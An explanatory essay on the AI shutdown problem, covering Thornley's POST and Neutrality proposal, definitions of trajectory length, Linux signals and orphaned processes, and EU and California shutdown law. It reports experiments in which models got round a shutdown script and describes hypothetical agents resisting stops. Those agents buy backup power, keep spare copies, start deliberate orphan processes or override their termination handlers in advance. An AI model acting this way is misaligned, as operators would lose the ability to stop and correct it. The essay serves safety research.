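# Defining trajectory length and shutdown for AI agents in open-ended environments

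## The shutdown problem and agents that are neutral about how long they run

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing artificial agents (AI systems that pursue goals) so that people can turn them off. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, divides it into three requirements. The agent must shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, must not try to prevent or cause the button press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses much the same three requirements.

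The shutdown problem would be trivial if agents did not have to be competent, since an agent that sat idle would solve it. But that solution would not help much, because if the only safe agents researchers can build are useless, some developer will build an unsafe one that does useful work.

Some AI systems pose no shutdown problem at all. MuZero, the game-playing system from DeepMind, does not know that people could switch it off and has no way to stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. An agent with a web browser, a channel for talking to people and some understanding of the wider world is in a different position. It could disable its off-switch, copy itself to another server or make threats. It would often have a reason to, because most goals are easier to achieve while running. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee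 if you're dead". (Talk of what an agent knows or wants is shorthand, in Thornley's usage, for how it acts.)

Nate Soares and colleagues set out the problem in 2015. One proposed solution began as an entry to a 2023 research contest, the AI Alignment Awards. Thornley developed it as the Incomplete Preferences Proposal in a 2024 essay, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) renamed it the POST-Agents Proposal and rebuilt the derivation. Later revisions include those of January and July 2026. The July abstract makes the same claims as that of Thornley's 2025 working paper for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford.

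### Why complete preferences cause trouble

Thornley models time as a series of discrete timesteps. At each one, the environment is in some state and the agent takes some action. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, or informally, one possible life of the agent. An agent rarely knows which trajectory an action will lead to, so it chooses between lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. These probabilities are the agent's own estimates and may be wrong.

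In this literature, an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would reliably choose X when it has to pick one of the two. If it would sometimes pick X and sometimes Y, it lacks a preference between them.

An agent can lack a preference in more than one way, and the proposal depends on the difference. Someone offered two envelopes, each containing three dollar bills, will take either. If a dollar is added to one envelope, they will take that one. They were indifferent between the envelopes, which means that any improvement to one, however small, settles the choice. Now suppose the same person is torn between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown, at particular salaries. Raising the clown's salary by a dollar probably won't settle the choice. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, a lack of preference that persists through at least some improvement or worsening of one option.

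Complete preferences have no gaps, so an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between any two options when it doesn't prefer either. Suppose such an agent makes money for its users and, among long lives, prefers one in which it makes $2 to one in which it makes $1. If it is indifferent between any given shorter life and the long $1 life, it must prefer the long $2 life to the shorter one. If it is instead indifferent between the shorter life and the long $2 life, it must prefer the shorter life to the long $1 life. The agent therefore prefers either earlier or later shutdown in at least one of the two comparisons. Such preferences become more numerous when the agent's preferences are finer. Thornley considers an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 pairs of a short life with a long one. The agent can lack a preference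 in at most six of these pairs, so in at least 30 it prefers either earlier or later shutdown.

From six conditions that mostly look harmless, Thornley proves that an agent that prefers the shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and that an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. Thornley also proves that any agent with even a little patience will in some cases accept a worse result now in order to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will give up more. Patience is part of what makes an agent useful, so developers can't simply train it away. An agent that seeks shutdown is less alarming than one that resists it, but it is still a nuisance, because misbehaving is an easy way to get someone to press the button.

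### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley's way out is to give up completeness on purpose. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, describes the aim as agents that are "neutral about when they get shut down". The condition that researchers would train into the agent is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. In words, the agent cares how a life of a given length goes, and has no preference between lives of different lengths. In the January 2026 revision of Thornley's paper the condition has two parts:

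1. For many pairs of trajectories of the same length, the agent prefers one to the other.
2. For every pair of trajectories of different lengths, the agent lacks a preference.

Length means the time until shutdown. A life in which shutdown never comes counts as having one more possible length.

The lack of preference in part 2 must hold however large the incentive. A person torn between accountancy and clowning would presumably become a clown for an extra billion dollars, but nothing added to a long trajectory makes a POST-agent prefer it to a short one. Part 1 is also necessary. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates POST for "histories" and keeps only the restriction that a preference between two histories requires them to be the same length. An agent with no preferences at all would satisfy that version but would be useless.

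Under POST alone, an agent might sometimes resist shutdown. If resisting led for certain to a long life and allowing shutdown led for certain to a short one, the agent would have no preference between the two and would choose at random. Thornley replies that capable agents never face this choice, because they give every trajectory-length some probability whatever they do. So they always choose between same-length lotteries, which give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory-lengths, though the probabilities may differ. For example, a lottery with probability 0.6 on length 1 and 0.4 on length 2 is same-length with one that has 0.9 on length 1 and 0.1 on length 2. Neither is same-length with a lottery that is certain to end at length 1.

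POST concerns single trajectories, but agents choose between lotteries over trajectories, so the argument also needs a condition on lotteries. Thornley shows that an agent will have preferences only between same-length lotteries if it satisfies POST and three further conditions that competent agents should satisfy anyway.

The argument moves from an agent's preferences to its behaviour through a principle called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Under this principle, an agent with no preference among a set of outcomes won't give anything up to shift probability between them. For example, if an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose the flavour of a free cone, a customer with no preference among the flavours on the wheel won't pay a dollar to bias it towards one of them. Thornley expects ordinary training to teach agents to behave this way, since an agent that paid for such shifts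 would be wasting its user's money.

Put trajectory-lengths in place of flavours and the result is Neutrality: the agent never pays a cost to shift probability between trajectory-lengths. The exact version compares lotteries one length at a time. Write X(l) for what lottery X offers if the trajectory turns out to have length l. A neutral agent chooses X over Y, every time, whenever:

- X and Y are same-length lotteries;
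- for at least one length l that has positive probability, the agent prefers X(l) to Y(l);
- for every length l that has positive probability, the agent prefers X(l) to Y(l) or is indifferent between them.

The proof starts by dividing X into its parts, X(1), X(2) and so on, one for each length. The agent has no preference between any two of these parts, because they differ in length. Y spreads its probability over the same lengths, perhaps in different proportions. At every length Y's part is no better than X's, and at one or more lengths it is worse. Choosing Y would therefore mean accepting a worse part just to shift probability between lengths, which the ice cream principle rules out. For shutdown, the most important feature of the conditions is that they place no requirement on the probability of each length except that it be above zero.

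The terminology around Neutrality varies slightly across the literature. The 2024 essay describes a similar idea called Timestep Dominance, which scores each part of a lottery by its expected total utility. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Neutrality is a score for trained agents, and it is highest when an agent chooses every available length with equal probability. Choosing randomly among lengths is some evidence that an agent would refuse to give anything up to change how long it runs, but the two behaviors are distinct, and only the refusal keeps an agent from resisting shutdown.

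### Allow or Resist

In Thornley's example, developers try to give an agent good goals but end up with one that cares only about paperclips. The agent recognises that people now want to shut it down. Thornley writes a trajectory as a list of the number of paperclips made at each timestep, so ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩ means that the agent makes five paperclips, then four, then shuts down. This trajectory has length 2, because shutdown does not count towards the length.

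The agent can allow shutdown or resist it. If it resists, it gives up one paperclip at the first timestep but is much more likely to still be running at the second.

| | If the length is 1 | If the length is 2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | ⟨1, shutdown⟩, probability 0.9, total 1 | ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩, probability 0.1, total 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | ⟨0, shutdown⟩, probability 0.1, total 0 | ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩, probability 0.9, total 2 | 1.8 |

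An ordinary maximizer compares the expected totals in the last column. Allow is worth (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 3) = 1.2 paperclips and Resist is worth (0.1 × 0) + (0.9 × 2) = 1.8, so it resists. A neutral agent compares the options within each length. At length 1, Allow yields 1 paperclip and Resist yields 0. At length 2, Allow yields 3 and Resist yields 2. Resist's only advantage is a higher chance of running for the longer length, and a neutral agent won't give up a paperclip for that. All the conditions of Neutrality hold, and the agent allows shutdown every time.

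This reasoning can look like a well-known mistake. In a case that Thornley takes from the philosopher James Joyce, a shady character asks for $10 to protect a parked car. Whether the owner comes back to an intact windshield or a smashed one, they would rather have kept the $10. But it doesn't follow that they should refuse to pay, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely. Thornley answers that the car owner prefers paying and having an intact windshield to not paying and having a smashed one. The POST-agent has no such preference for ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ over ⟨1, shutdown⟩, since these trajectories have different lengths. The reasoning would be a mistake for anyone who cares which outcome comes about, and the agent does not care which length comes about. That seems right, but the answer depends on the agent having no preference between lengths. If training leaves even a modest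 preference for longer trajectories, the agent has grounds to resist shutdown, just as the car owner has grounds to pay.

A condition called Resisting Shutdown is Costly (ReSIC) generalizes this case. It holds when, however the agent might resist shutdown, it could do at least as well at every length, and better at some length, by allowing shutdown. More precisely, for each available way R of resisting, there is an available way A of allowing such that A and R are same-length lotteries, the agent prefers A(l) to R(l) for at least one length l with positive probability, and for every other such length it prefers A(l) or is indifferent.

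These are the conditions of Neutrality with A and R filled in, so a neutral agent prefers A to R. For choices with more than two options, Thornley adds a rule called Maximality, under which the agent never picks an option if it prefers another available one, and picks at random among the remaining options. A neutral agent therefore never resists shutdown when ReSIC is true.

The proof is sound, so its practical relevance depends on how often ReSIC holds. Training alone cannot settle that, because ReSIC depends partly on what options are available to the agent. Thornley argues for ReSIC on the grounds that resisting shutdown always uses up some time, energy or computing power, which the agent could nearly always have used to pursue its goals. The paper allows for exceptions, including resistance by accident. A parallel condition is that seeking shutdown also uses up resources. Where this holds,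 a neutral agent will not seek shutdown.

### What neutrality costs and what it leaves open

Neutrality alone does little to ensure that an agent is competent. Suppose that an agent can add $1 to its user's account now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later, with a 1% chance of shutdown in between. The first option is better at the shorter trajectory length and the second is better at the longer one, so Neutrality does not determine which the agent chooses. Thornley therefore extends it to Neutrality+, under which the agent maximizes expected utility as if it could not change the probabilities of the different lengths. Such an agent behaves roughly like a person who is certain that they cannot affect their chance of dying at any given moment. If that chance is small, the person still invests for the future but sees no point in using resources to stay alive.

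A neutral agent will also be reckless. Suppose it can either earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of shutdown at the next timestep, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. If its later earnings are the same either way, it will steal, because stealing is better at every trajectory length. Thornley argues in the 2024 essay that no shutdownable agent can avoid this. The same sums and probabilities could describe a choice between earning $1 while spending some effort on disabling the shutdown button and earning $2 by leaving the button alone and concentrating on work. An agent that looks only at those numbers and refuses to steal will therefore disable the button. The remedy is to shut down an agent that steals and retrain it so that it counts stealing as a drawback at every trajectory length, which is possible because the agent does not resist.

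Thornley also doesn't claim to have solved alignment. An agent can satisfy POST and still have terrible preferences among lives of the same length. The essay closes with seven open issues. Will agents keep their preferential gaps, or fill them in over time? How should the proposal answer Audere's theorem, which seems to show that any shutdownable and useful agent has circular preferences? Will agents "manage the news", arranging to be shut down after bad news and to keep running after good news? Could an agent block the button without trying to, for example by building a lemonade stand on top of it? Could other agents easily manipulate it? Would the training work? And how can developers get an agent to repair a broken button, and to create only helpers that also accept correction? Thornley discusses managing the news and accidental blocking at length in the later paper.

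None of the seven papers discusses what counts as a shutdown or what makes two trajectories equally long. Applying Neutrality requires sorting trajectories by length before comparing them, so the argument depends on facts about when shutdown happens and which trajectories have the same length. Simple models supply both. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes gridworld experiments by Cullen and colleagues in which an agent collects coins and can make the game longer by stepping on a button. The program counts the timesteps and ends the game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* represents shutdown as a variable that takes the value 1 or 0.

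Whether a neutral agent resists being stopped can depend on which events count as shutdown. Thornley does not work through the following variation, but it follows from the definitions. In this variation, the paperclip numbers stay the same, but the stops in the table do not count as shutdown, perhaps because they are crashes or pauses. Shutdown comes at timestep 10 whatever the agent does, and the agent makes nothing between its stop and that timestep. All four trajectories now have the same length, so POST permits preferences among them. An agent that cares only about paperclips prefers an expected 1.8 to an expected 1.2, so it resists the stop even though it is still neutral.

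Real deployments don't come with a step counter. Operators may pause an agent and resume it a week later, copy it, run many instances at once, or give it helpers, and the agent may leave processes running after it stops. It is then unclear which of these events counts as shutdown and which trajectories have the same length.

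## What gets switched off in a real deployment

A commercial AI agent is several programs working together, often on machines that belong to different companies. One part is the model, which consists largely of numbers called weights. The developer loads the weights onto its servers, which take in text and return text. A second program, often on the customer's own machine, turns the model into an agent by running in a loop. It sends the model the task and a record of everything so far, receives a reply that may contain a command, carries out the command and sends back the result. Someone who wants to "shut down the agent" could stop any of these parts without stopping the others.

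A hypothetical agent, built from ordinary parts, maintains the billing system of a small software firm. Its loop runs on a server in the firm's office, and it holds a key to the firm's cloud account. It has started two helpers, each running its own loop and calling the same model. One tests code on the office server, and the other converts old customer records on a machine that the agent rented through the cloud account. The agent has also set the cloud provider's scheduler to start a new session of the agent at 2 a.m. every night. That session reads a file of notes and repairs whatever broke during the day. Each running loop, with its own context and tools, is an instance of the model.

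At 5 p.m. an engineer decides to stop the agent. The engineer has at least nine options.

| What the engineer or developer stops | What ends | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| One call to the model | The reply in progress | The loop, which may just send the request again |
| The session | The current conversation | Both helpers, the nightly job and any saved transcript from which the session could resume |
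| The agent's process | The agent's own loop | Both helpers and the nightly job |
| Everything on the office server | The agent and the testing helper | The records helper and the nightly job |
| The nightly schedule | Future 2 a.m. sessions | A nightly session already under way, and everything else |
| The notes file | The agent's memory of earlier sessions | Everything now running |
| The cloud key | New requests that use the key | The rented machine and the programs on it |
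| The served model version | Replies to every customer using that version | The loops, which may switch to another model, and all ordinary software |
| The developer's weights | Any further use of the developer's copies | Copies that other people hold, and all ordinary software |

Suppose the engineer stops the agent's process at 5 p.m. The records helper keeps editing customer records until it finishes at 9 p.m., and at 2 a.m. a new instance opens the notes and picks up the work. The length of the trajectory depends on what counts as the agent. The trajectory ended at 5 p.m. if the agent is only that one process, and at 9 p.m. if the agent includes the helpers. If the nightly sessions belong to the same agent, it hasn't shut down at all.

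The last two rows of the table can also mislead, because withdrawing the model is a less complete stop than it looks. Every loop that depends on the model fails at its next call, but other software the agent has started can keep running. If the records helper has written a conversion script and started it, for example, the script will go on changing records after the developer has deleted every copy of the weights, because it never calls the model.

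### Asking, killing and suspending

Operating systems offer more precise ways of stopping things. On Linux and similar systems a running program is a process, and people stop a process by sending it a signal. Three signals matter here:

- SIGTERM asks the process to exit. The program can first save its files, close its connections and tell its own helpers to stop. It can also ignore the signal.
- SIGKILL makes the kernel, the core of the operating system, end the process without running any more of its code.
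- SIGSTOP makes the kernel freeze the process. Its contents stay in memory, and a later signal, SIGCONT, lets it continue from where it stopped.

No program can ignore SIGKILL or SIGSTOP. SIGSTOP suspends a process but preserves its state, so it is hard to say whether suspension counts as shutdown for an agent with preferences about shutdown.

Thornley's first requirement is that the agent shut down when someone presses the button. This applies to SIGTERM, which a program can obey or ignore, but not to SIGKILL, which stops the program without giving it a chance to respond. To avoid being stopped by SIGKILL, an agent would have to act beforehand, perhaps by copying itself to another machine or removing the engineer's access. Thornley's second requirement, that the agent not try to prevent the button press, is therefore more relevant to forced stops.

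SIGTERM and SIGKILL both go to the program that runs the loop, and the model normally isn't told about either. The program could be written to warn the model in one last call after SIGTERM, but after SIGKILL it can't make another call.

Stopping a process also doesn't necessarily stop the processes it started. If a parent process ends before its child, the child becomes an orphan and keeps running. Linux assigns it a new parent, usually process number 1, the first to start when the machine boots. If the engineer sends SIGKILL to the billing agent, the testing helper can keep running as an orphan, because the agent ends before it can stop the helper. SIGTERM is less forceful, but it would have ended both if the agent's loop had been written to stop the helper before exiting.

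Engineers can deal with orphans by sending a signal to a whole group of processes at once, or by running the agent in a container, an isolated set of processes on one machine. When the container's first process ends, the kernel kills the rest. To stop a container, Docker, a widely used container program, by default sends SIGTERM, waits ten seconds and then sends SIGKILL. But these methods can't stop the records helper on its rented machine or the scheduler at the cloud provider, because a kernel controls only the processes on its own machine.

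Most orphaned processes result from careless programming. An agent could also create one on purpose, since a program can start a child outside its own process group. An engineer looking at the list of running processes might not be able to tell whether an orphan was accidental or deliberate.

### What the law means by stopping

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button "or a similar procedure". The procedure must allow the system to "come to a halt in a safe state".

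"Interrupt" doesn't imply a permanent stop, so freezing the process might be enough. "Safe state" is more demanding because it concerns the condition things are in after the stop. Killing the records helper halfway through would stop it, but would leave half the firm's customers in the old format and half in the new. "System" is the hardest word to apply to the billing agent, because the provision on stopping does not specify whether the system includes a helper on another machine or a session that will start at 2 a.m. The provision also doesn't mention weights or copies of the model. The article covers undoing the system's work in a separate requirement that overseers be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

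These duties do not yet apply. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and, according to the National Law Review, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates. An agent that only maintains billing software would probably fall outside both categories, but one that assessed customers' credit could fall within the first.

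California came close to adopting a much broader definition. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, would have required developers, before training a very large model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of a covered model's training and of all covered models and their derivatives that the developer controls. At first, covered models would have been mainly those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Derivatives included unmodified copies, some copies that had been trained further (fine-tuned), and copies combined with other software.

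If the billing agent's model were large enough, a full shutdown would stop the developer from serving it. All the loops would then fail at their next call to the model, including the one due to start at 2 a.m. The developer's other customers would lose the model too. The bill addressed some of this disruption by requiring developers to take into account the risk to critical infrastructure. Even after the shutdown, the conversion script would keep running, the rented machine would stay on and the cloud key would still work.

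Copies of the model outside the developer's control, such as those another company had downloaded or a thief had taken, would also keep running after a full shutdown in this sense. The bill treated theft and escape of weights separately, as safety incidents that developers had to report within 72 hours. The definition required models to stop operating, but it set no minimum period and did not require anyone to delete the weights, so a developer could have completed a full shutdown and restarted everything the next day.

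The bill used the same phrase differently for operators of large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control". This covered machines as well as models, so it could have included a customer's own copy of the weights, and perhaps an ordinary script running beside it, neither of which the developer could stop.

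Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he criticized the bill for focusing on the most expensive models and not considering where people deployed them. The quoted passages contain no objection to the shutdown requirement.

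The committee analysed a successor bill, SB 53, for a hearing in July 2025. Amendments planned at that point would have required large developers to disclose whether they could carry out a full shutdown, but not to have that ability. The requirement covered only developers who kept control of their models. In the committee's view, models with public weights "cannot be fully shut down under any circumstance". A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that by September the disclosure was no longer on the list of what developers had to publish.

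SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. The copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), contains no shutdown requirement among its definitions and developer duties. Large developers must describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, which include loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 therefore retains from SB 1047 a duty to plan for and report the kind of event in which somebody might want to stop a model, but it does not define stopping one.

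### Retired models and stored weights

Developers regularly withdraw models for commercial reasons, and a model withdrawn from one product may remain available in another. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from the ChatGPT app but kept it available through its API. Someone who used only the app could have believed that OpenAI had shut the model down. After users complained, OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying ChatGPT subscribers within days.

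A model that has left every product may still exist in storage. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. One of its reasons was that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. As long as the company keeps this promise, retiring a model is more like suspending it than destroying it.

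Keeping the weights does not preserve everything that made up a particular agent, however. If Anthropic restored the billing agent's model in ten years but the firm had deleted the notes and transcripts, the restored model would have no information about the billing system. A newer model that read the old notes could continue the work tomorrow. Whether either model would be the same agent depends on which layer the definition uses to identify an agent.

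If an agent counted as shut down only when nobody could ever run its model again, almost no crash, kill or retirement in ordinary use would be a shutdown, because copies of the weights would usually remain. The paperclip agent in the earlier variation resisted a stop precisely because that stop did not count as shutdown, and under this definition the same would be true of nearly every stop.

### From a button to a request

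In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad restates the problem without a button. He asks for agents that shut down on request in circumstances C, do not try to prevent such requests in C, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. The paper focuses mainly on circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Unlike Thornley, Thorstad allows the agent to cause shutdown requests, because it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when the alternative is catastrophe.

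A button stops only what its makers have connected it to, whereas a request can specify what should stop. The engineer could ask the billing agent to end both helpers, cancel the nightly job and then exit. Experiments that Thorstad discusses suggest that being specific helps. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models how to shut themselves down, by continuing to ask for the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team explained that a more capable system would replace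 the models.

Thorstad sees these results as a reason to be cautious about claims that models resist shutdown. The results come from a single harmless task and from models now more than a year old, but they suggest that some apparent resistance came from confusion about which action would count as shutting down. A clear definition of shutdown would therefore be useful in the request as well as in the theory.

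Replacing the button with a request also narrows the problem to stops that the agent must carry out itself, as with SIGTERM, and leaves out forced stops such as SIGKILL. Read literally, Thorstad's conditions would allow an agent to honour every request while keeping a spare copy where no forced stop could reach it. A condition in the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues might rule this out, because it requires the agent to preserve its programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system as it changes. Thorstad sets that condition aside as out of scope, but it may be the most important one for the billing agent, since the agent itself changed the system by adding the helpers and the nightly job.

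The request also becomes part of the agent's history. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about what people want will not be indifferent between stopping when asked and carrying on. It may also treat the request as evidence that something is going wrong. POST allows an agent to prefer doing what people ask, but only between trajectories of the same length. After a request, it could prefer leaving the off-switch alone to tampering with it if both trajectories were equally long, but not if obeying made its trajectory shorter.

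The reference to circumstances would let people ask for different kinds of stop in different situations, though Thorstad does not develop the idea this way. Ending the session is enough if the billing agent has made a bad edit to a test file, but not if the records helper is destroying customer data and would keep running. Trajectory-length can't be this flexible, because POST applies to every pair of trajectories and so needs one measure for all of them. Suppose a trajectory ended when the session ended during routine work, but when the last helper stopped during an emergency. An agent that could turn routine work into an emergency could then change the length of its trajectory without changing how long any process ran.

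## Measuring length by the arrival of a shutdown signal

A measure of trajectory-length needs a unit and an event that ends the count. There are three obvious candidates:

- decision steps, the number of actions the agent takes before it stops running;
- clock time, the hours and minutes from the agent's start until it stops running;
- time until a signal, the steps or hours from the agent's start until it receives a particular message telling it to shut down.

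Thornley's formal definition counts timesteps, each consisting of one state and one action, but the discussion of robots in traffic uses the phrase "lengths of time". The two measures are equivalent in a gridworld, where the agent makes one move per timestep, but they diverge within minutes for the billing agent.

Thornley gives no procedure for choosing a measure. Two tests follow from the structure of POST, though neither comes from a published source.

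The control test is whether the agent can change how much control people have over it without changing the trajectory's length. POST removes only preferences between trajectories of different lengths. If people have less control in one of two equally long trajectories, the agent may prefer that one and may give up something else it values to bring it about.

The relevance test is whether length can change while nothing that people care about changes. If it can, neutrality about that difference keeps the agent from ranking two outcomes that people may want it to rank, without making anyone safer.

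Decision steps do badly on both. Suppose the billing agent will shut down after 100 steps and earns 1 unit of whatever it values for each hour it runs. If every step is a one-minute command, it earns about 1.7 units. If every step is a one-hour command, it earns 100. Both runs are 100 steps long, so a POST-agent can prefer the slow one, and this agent would give up as many as about 98 units to get it. If its program checks for messages only between steps, an engineer who could have interrupted it every minute must now wait up to an hour. Decision steps also do badly on relevance, because editing two files with one command does the same work as editing them with two, but using two makes the trajectory a step longer.

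Clock time closes the slow-command loophole but opens others. An agent can take 60 actions in an hour or 6,000, and a person can follow only the slower run. A server that sits idle overnight adds twelve hours to the length without changing anything. A deliberate pause does the same and is harder to classify. An agent that administers a server may also be able to reset the clock. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) asks evaluators to protect shutdown controls and activity records from modification by the agents, and a clock that defines length would need the same protection.

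A bigger problem with both measures is that anything that stops the agent, including a crash, ends the count, so a neutral agent would not give up anything to avoid crashing. Thornley introduces the shutdown signal to deal with this.

### The robot at the roadside

Thornley suggests defining shutdown as "the receipt of some specific signal indicating that the agent should shut itself down". Under this definition, a collision, a flat battery or a software fault does not end a trajectory. If the signal never arrives, the trajectory's length is "never received", which counts as a separate length. A robot destroyed by a lorry on its first day and a robot that works for ten years have trajectories of the same length if neither receives the signal, so a POST-agent can prefer the ten years of work.

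In Thornley's example, Cross or Wait, a robot that collects rubbish comes to a busy road. It can cross at once or wait for a gap in the traffic. It is certain that the shutdown signal will arrive at timestep 5 whatever it does.

| Option | Trajectory | Probability | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | ⟨1, 1, 1, 1, shutdown⟩ | 0.5 | 4 |
| Cross | ⟨0, 0, 0, 0, shutdown⟩ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wait | ⟨0, 1, 1, 1, shutdown⟩ | 1 | 3 |

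Crossing has an expected utility of (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 0) = 2, and waiting has an expected utility of 3. All three trajectories have length 4, so neutrality doesn't stop the robot from comparing these figures, and it waits. In the 2024 essay, the robot works for one timestep before it reaches the road, which raises the expected utility of crossing to 3 and of waiting to 4.

Thornley does not work out what would happen if a collision counted as shutdown. In that case, a collision at the first timestep would end the trajectory at length 0. Suppose waiting also carries a 1% risk of a collision, so that either option could lead to either length. At length 4, crossing yields 4 and waiting yields 3, while at length 0 both yield nothing. Crossing is therefore better at one length and no worse at the other, so a neutral robot would always cross, even if it had a 99% chance of being hit.

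The signal definition solves the problem in the robot example, but the example assumes that a wrecked robot can still receive a signal at timestep 5. If the car also destroys the receiver, the trajectory's length is "never received". Crossing is then better than not crossing at length 4 (4 against 3) but worse at "never received" (about 0 against 3, counting only the first four timesteps), so neutrality doesn't determine whether the robot crosses.

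Neutrality+ does settle it, but the answer depends on the weight given to each length. Thornley shows that developers can set these weights in training, so that the agent acts as if the lengths had whatever fixed probabilities they choose. Let *w* be the weight on "never received" and 1 − *w* the weight on length 4. Crossing is worth 4(1 − *w*) and waiting is worth 3, so the robot waits only if *w* is more than a quarter. A robot trained to treat a missing signal as very unlikely might therefore still drive into traffic. The threshold is lower if a robot that never receives the signal goes on working for years.

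Thornley's 2024 essay avoids this difficulty by measuring the time until someone presses the shutdown button, which can happen whether or not the robot is able to notice. But this measure has its own drawback when an agent can cut the wire.

### Cutting the power

The robot avoids cars because a collision doesn't change its trajectory length. It has the same reason to avoid being stopped by anything other than the shutdown signal, even when people intend the stop.

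Suppose an agent earns 1 unit per timestep and is certain to receive the shutdown signal after four working steps. It learns that its operators will cut the power after the first step. A small receiver with its own battery will register the signal on schedule whether or not the agent has power. The agent can buy a backup power supply for 1 unit to keep itself running.

Without the backup, the agent's trajectory is ⟨1, 0, 0, 0, shutdown⟩, for a total of 1. With the backup, it is ⟨0, 1, 1, 1, shutdown⟩, for a total of 3. The trajectories are the same length, so the agent prefers the one with the higher total and buys the backup. It would buy the backup at any price below 3 units.

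This case is not in Thornley's papers, but it relies only on assumptions that Cross or Wait already uses. The agent gives up one unit now to avoid losing three later, just as the robot does at the roadside. Like the paperclip agent whose crashes and pauses did not count as shutdown, it resists while remaining neutral. An operator at the circuit breaker is another hazard to it, like a car, because the definition distinguishes stops by whether a signal arrives, not by whether anyone wanted them.

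If the power cut disables the receiver as well, the agent faces the robot's problem with slightly different numbers. At length 4, where the cut evidently failed, going without the backup yields 4 and buying it yields 3. At "never received", going without yields about 1 and buying still yields 3. The agent therefore buys the backup if the weight on "never received" is more than a third. With a weight between a quarter and a third, an agent would wait for traffic but not buy the backup, only because the collision destroys four units of value and the power cut destroys three. The definition doesn't guarantee that the threshold for waiting is lower than the threshold for buying.

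Ordinary software has stops of this kind. Electric, which publishes a system for running agents, documents signals named after those in Linux. The system passes SIGTERM to the agent's code but handles SIGKILL and SIGSTOP itself. An engineer can therefore stop the agent with either a signal its code receives or one it doesn't.

Electric also keeps a record of signals sent to each agent, so a developer could treat an entry in that record as receipt, which would make SIGKILL a shutdown signal. If receipt instead means that the signal reaches the agent's code, or reaches the model as text, SIGKILL is incapacitation. Thornley's wording fits these narrower readings better, since the agent is to shut *itself* down.

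The proposed training also measures length by the arrival of a shutdown signal. In the 2024 essay, each training episode ends with a notice on the agent's screen that shutdown will occur at the next timestep. Other notices offer to bring shutdown forward by five timesteps or delay it by ten, and the agent learns to choose randomly. An agent trained this way has learned to be neutral about when the notice appears, but it may not have learned anything about stops that come without one.

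### Ignoring a signal

The signal definition also leaves out what the agent does after the signal arrives. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt represent a shutdown problem as a chain of five parts: a decision by the AI system, the human's response, a second decision by the system about whether to obey, the shutdown itself, and the value of the result to the human. A count that ends when the signal arrives excludes both the decision to obey and the shutdown, so a trajectory has the same length whether the agent obeys or carries on.

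After receiving the signal, a neutral agent's behavior depends on whether its preferences cover later events. If they do, it will prefer to continue whenever it has worthwhile work left. If they don't, it has no reason either to continue or to stop. Thornley's 2024 essay avoids this problem by stipulating that the button sends a signal that "causes the agent to shut down immediately", so the shutdown mechanism stops the agent. The later definition, read literally, relies on the agent to stop itself.

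An agent may also determine its response to a shutdown signal long before anyone sends one. QNX, which makes an operating system, explains that a program can arrange in advance to override its default response to SIGTERM, a termination signal. An agent that edits its own program could do this weeks before an engineer tries to stop it.

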